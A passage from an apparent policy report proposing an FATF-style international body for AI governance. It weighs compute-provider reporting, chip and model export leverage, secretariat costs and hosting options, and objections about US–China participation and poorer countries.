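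Companies that rent out computing power would check their systems for signs of violations by developers and report them to the organisation, much as banks report suspicious payments. Every member would impose the same duty, so a provider would not lose customers to a less strict rival in another member country. Leading developers would also share information directly, and governments could later set up a worldwide register of computing power.

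The United States and China have more than four-fifths of the world's computing power for AI. Trager would give both permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but would hold them to the same standards as everyone else. If they stayed out at first, he would start without them. American and Chinese companies would still have to follow the rules to keep their customers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf. He accepts that the organisation could not detect secret government programmes unless states also agreed to track chips and allow inspections.

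The plan develops a proposal by Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) to certify jurisdictions and restrict trade with those that fail certification. It has several of FATF's advantages, including a quick start, and would need little money from governments. FATF has a host, and the new organisation would also need an employer for its staff.

The plan's legal review looks weak. FATF also began by reviewing laws and later had to test whether they worked. Reviewers who read a reporting rule in Washington would not know whether companies reported truthfully, so the information from computing providers would matter more than the legal review.

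The permanent seats also conflict with the lists of countries that breach the standards. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. A standard requiring outside evaluation would immediately put the United States in breach. If the core group had to agree unanimously on each listing, the United States could block its own, and so could China. One remedy is to exclude a country from the decision on its own case, as European governments did in 1992 when they suspended Yugoslavia from the forerunner of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The United States and China might not accept seats on those terms.

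FATF's history also suggests that a body founded within months would take years to exert pressure. FATF evaluated its first member two and a half years after its founding and did not publish a list of uncooperative countries until 2000.

### Chips, cloud services and models as pressure

FATF's lists hurt countries whose banks depend on accounts in a few financial centres. Dependence on imported AI technology is similar in some ways.

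Chips are even more concentrated than banking. The UN panel reported that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. But a bank account is a continuing service, whereas a country that lost its supply of chips would keep those it already had, which could run for years. Countries can also get access to chips despite controls. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions smuggling, and Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, says that American policy let Chinese developers use advanced chips in data centres abroad.

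Cloud computing is the closest match to a bank account. The provider knows the customer, bills monthly for usage and can stop the service within hours. However, many of the largest developers own their data centres, so they would be reporting on themselves. A provider that only rents out machines can see how much computing a customer uses, but often cannot see what the customer is training. It would also need protection if it reported a customer wrongly. Some providers also build models that compete with their customers' models.

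Governments can withhold models fastest, as the United States showed in June. The penalty is far milder than losing dollar payments, because other models are available. *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* (Pyzyk, 2026) argues that export controls help limit access to the most advanced systems but do little to stop the spread of less advanced ones, especially as developers publish models that anyone can run. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. On that estimate, a complete break would set Chinese developers back about seven more months, which matters in a race.

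Each member would also need laws to act on a listing, as FATF's members do. Several governments already license exports of advanced chips or the machines that make them. Few can legally order a cloud provider to drop a customer because an international body has listed the customer's country.

The pressure would be strongest against a country that imports its AI technology and has no frontier developer. This would be useful, because such a country could host carelessly run data centres, but most of the danger comes from models developed in the United States and China. It is hard to imagine the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan together refusing to supply American companies, since all three depend on Washington for security. American banks' complaints about Basel's capital rules and the 2026 exemption of American groups from much of the minimum tax suggest that other countries would adjust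 before the United States did.

Market access gives smaller countries a better tool. Italy got changes to ChatGPT in 2023 by acting alone, and a developer would find it much harder to abandon the combined markets of a group that included the EU, India and Japan. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr recommend this approach, according to PYMNTS's summary of their essay. They want middle powers to require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined markets, and to agree on a common programme before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

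### A secretariat of 30 in four homes

Suppose governments wanted a secretariat of 30 people to draft AI standards and organise reviews of national laws. The table below assumes that each home would offer terms like those of its closest existing case: FATF for the OECD, the FSB for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Codex for a UN agency, and ICAO for a new treaty organisation. All the costs are estimates.

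| Question | OECD | BIS | UN agency | New treaty organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the mandate? | Ministers or leaders, with the OECD council's consent to host | G20 leaders, with the BIS board's consent to host | The agency's member states, by vote | States that ratify the treaty |
| What is the legal form? | Uses the OECD's legal personality | Uses the BIS's, or forms a Swiss association | Uses the agency's | Has its own |
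| Who employs the staff? | The OECD, under a head whom the body's members choose | The BIS, with secondees | The agency, with secondees | The organisation |
| Who pays, and how much a year? | Members, by formula: €5.4 million to €6.8 million | The BIS, from its profits: 12 million Swiss francs | The agency's members through their dues, plus donors: $7 million | Members, by formula: 9 million Canadian dollars, including ten support staff |
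| Who may join? | States that existing members admit | Authorities that existing members admit | All the agency's members | States that ratify, on the treaty's terms |
| Why do states follow the standards? | Peer review and lists | Members promise to adopt them and review one another | Trade law, if the WTO accepts them as international standards | A duty to apply each standard or report a difference, plus audits |
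| How can it end? | Ministers end or change the mandate | Either side gives a year's notice before a five-year term ends | The agency's members vote to close it | States withdraw one by one, with a year's notice |

The estimates multiply each existing body's cost per person by 30. For FATF, dividing its budget of about €15.4 million by 86 staff gives the lower figure, and dividing it by 68, its staff in mid-2024, gives the higher one. At FATF's rate, the OECD's fee would be €0.3 million to €0.4 million. The Codex figure is probably too low because it uses a budget from the 2010s, and it leaves out the meetings that host governments pay for. ICAO spends a quarter of its budget on support services, so a stand-alone body would need about 40 people for 30 of them to work on standards and reviews. Canada provides most of ICAO's premises, and a new organisation would need a similarly generous government.

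The BIS option would cost about $15 million, roughly twice as much as each of the other three, partly because the FSB pays high salaries and contributes to its American staff's taxes. That is still only about 1 per cent of the BIS's annual profit. The others would cost $6 million to $8 million each, close to the $5 million to $7 million that Brookings considered necessary for a new international body. Cost would therefore probably not decide the choice, though none of these sums would pay for laboratories to test frontier models.

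The time between deciding to create a body and opening it would depend heavily on the host. Ministers could found a body at the OECD or the BIS with one declaration and a hosting agreement, if the host was willing. ICAO's treaty took effect 28 months after the Chicago conference, and an interim body operated in the meantime. A UN agency would have to wait for its governing conference, then share its budget with the new programme. The Codex Commission first met in 1963, two years after FAO's decision to create it.

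The choice of home would also affect which governments could block the new body. The OECD's council normally decides by consensus, so the United States could stop the OECD from hosting a body that Washington disliked. In a UN agency, the United States could not stop a majority, but it could leave or withhold its dues, and it has recently done both at WHO. China could not block a decision at the OECD, but its membership of FATF, which the OECD hosts, shows that it will join a body there if it gets a full seat.

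The BIS has the best access to both powers because the American and Chinese central banks sit on its board, but it is the least likely to agree to host the new body. Its job is to serve central banks, and its board would have to explain why their profits should pay for rules on biological risks. It would make more sense as a home for standards on AI in banking, on which the FSB has already published draft practices.

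### Objections and replies

Companies proposed the June forum, and critics suspect that the companies want standards that suit them. Brookings argued in July that the executives mainly wanted one set of rules across their markets and that purely technical standards would give "the appearance of accountability but without substance." It still recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society take part and governments enforce the results. Brookings disclosed that it receives money from Google and Meta. Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to AI companies like his.

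Governments cannot keep companies out altogether, because developers know more than anyone about how their models behave. Codex lets industry observers comment but reserves voting for governments, and a new AI body could do the same. It would also need staff who could check what companies told it, which a staff of thirty could not do without the national institutes. A private body can easily consult outsiders without giving them a vote, as Appia does through its advisory council.

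The second objection is that the United States will not join. Trump opposed a global regulator in his UN speech, but his administration has been less hostile to American-led groups. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and mineral supply chains. Trager also notes that Trump said in November that he and Xi Jinping, China's leader, had agreed to introduce joint safeguards. The two governments had announced a dialogue on AI on 26 September, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

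A body could therefore start without the United States and let it join later. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, which suggests that American developers might follow the body's standards abroad even if the US government did not. That success would be limited, because a standard for releasing models does not control what a company does with them internally.

Some American critics distrust any agreement with China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its power to stop others from enforcing them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* similarly questions whether either power would accept limits without being able to confirm that the other was observing them. Trager's answer is to make trade conditional on compliance, which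 only works if members are prepared to list China as non-compliant. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) is more hopeful, at least about catastrophic risks. A first standard on something both sides fear, such as help with biological weapons, would test that hope with little sacrifice.

Rival bodies are already forming. WAICO has no G7 members. Pax Silica, the American group, had 24 signatories in August, and China was not among them. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining both could lose their place in Pax Silica. WAICO's agreement does not forbid dual membership. Kazakhstan has joined both, so its case will probably be the first to show whether the United States will act on the warning.

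Countries in between have reasons to avoid choosing a side. Kazakhstan and South Africa helped found WAICO, and their leaders also endorsed the September call for a UN institution. India has stayed out of WAICO and hopes to speak for developing countries itself. Rival bodies could avoid writing conflicting safety rules if both took their test methods from ISO or the network of AI institutes, although China does not belong to that network.

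The remaining objection concerns poorer countries. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that most of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it. Guterres made the same complaint in Shanghai, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Under Trager's plan, a country without any frontier developer could lose its supply of chips and models for failing to pass laws that its parliament lacked the staff to write.

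A body could reduce that risk by reviewing only countries with large data centres or advanced developers, just as FATF now concentrates on countries with large financial sectors. It could also pay for legal and technical help before it listed any country. *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank RUSI, warns that FATF's new campaign against fraud depends on giving poorer countries the means to act. Such help would cost more than a secretariat of 30 could afford, and it would not give those countries a vote. A UN agency would give them one from the start, but the governments of countries with leading developers would then have less reason to put its decisions into law.
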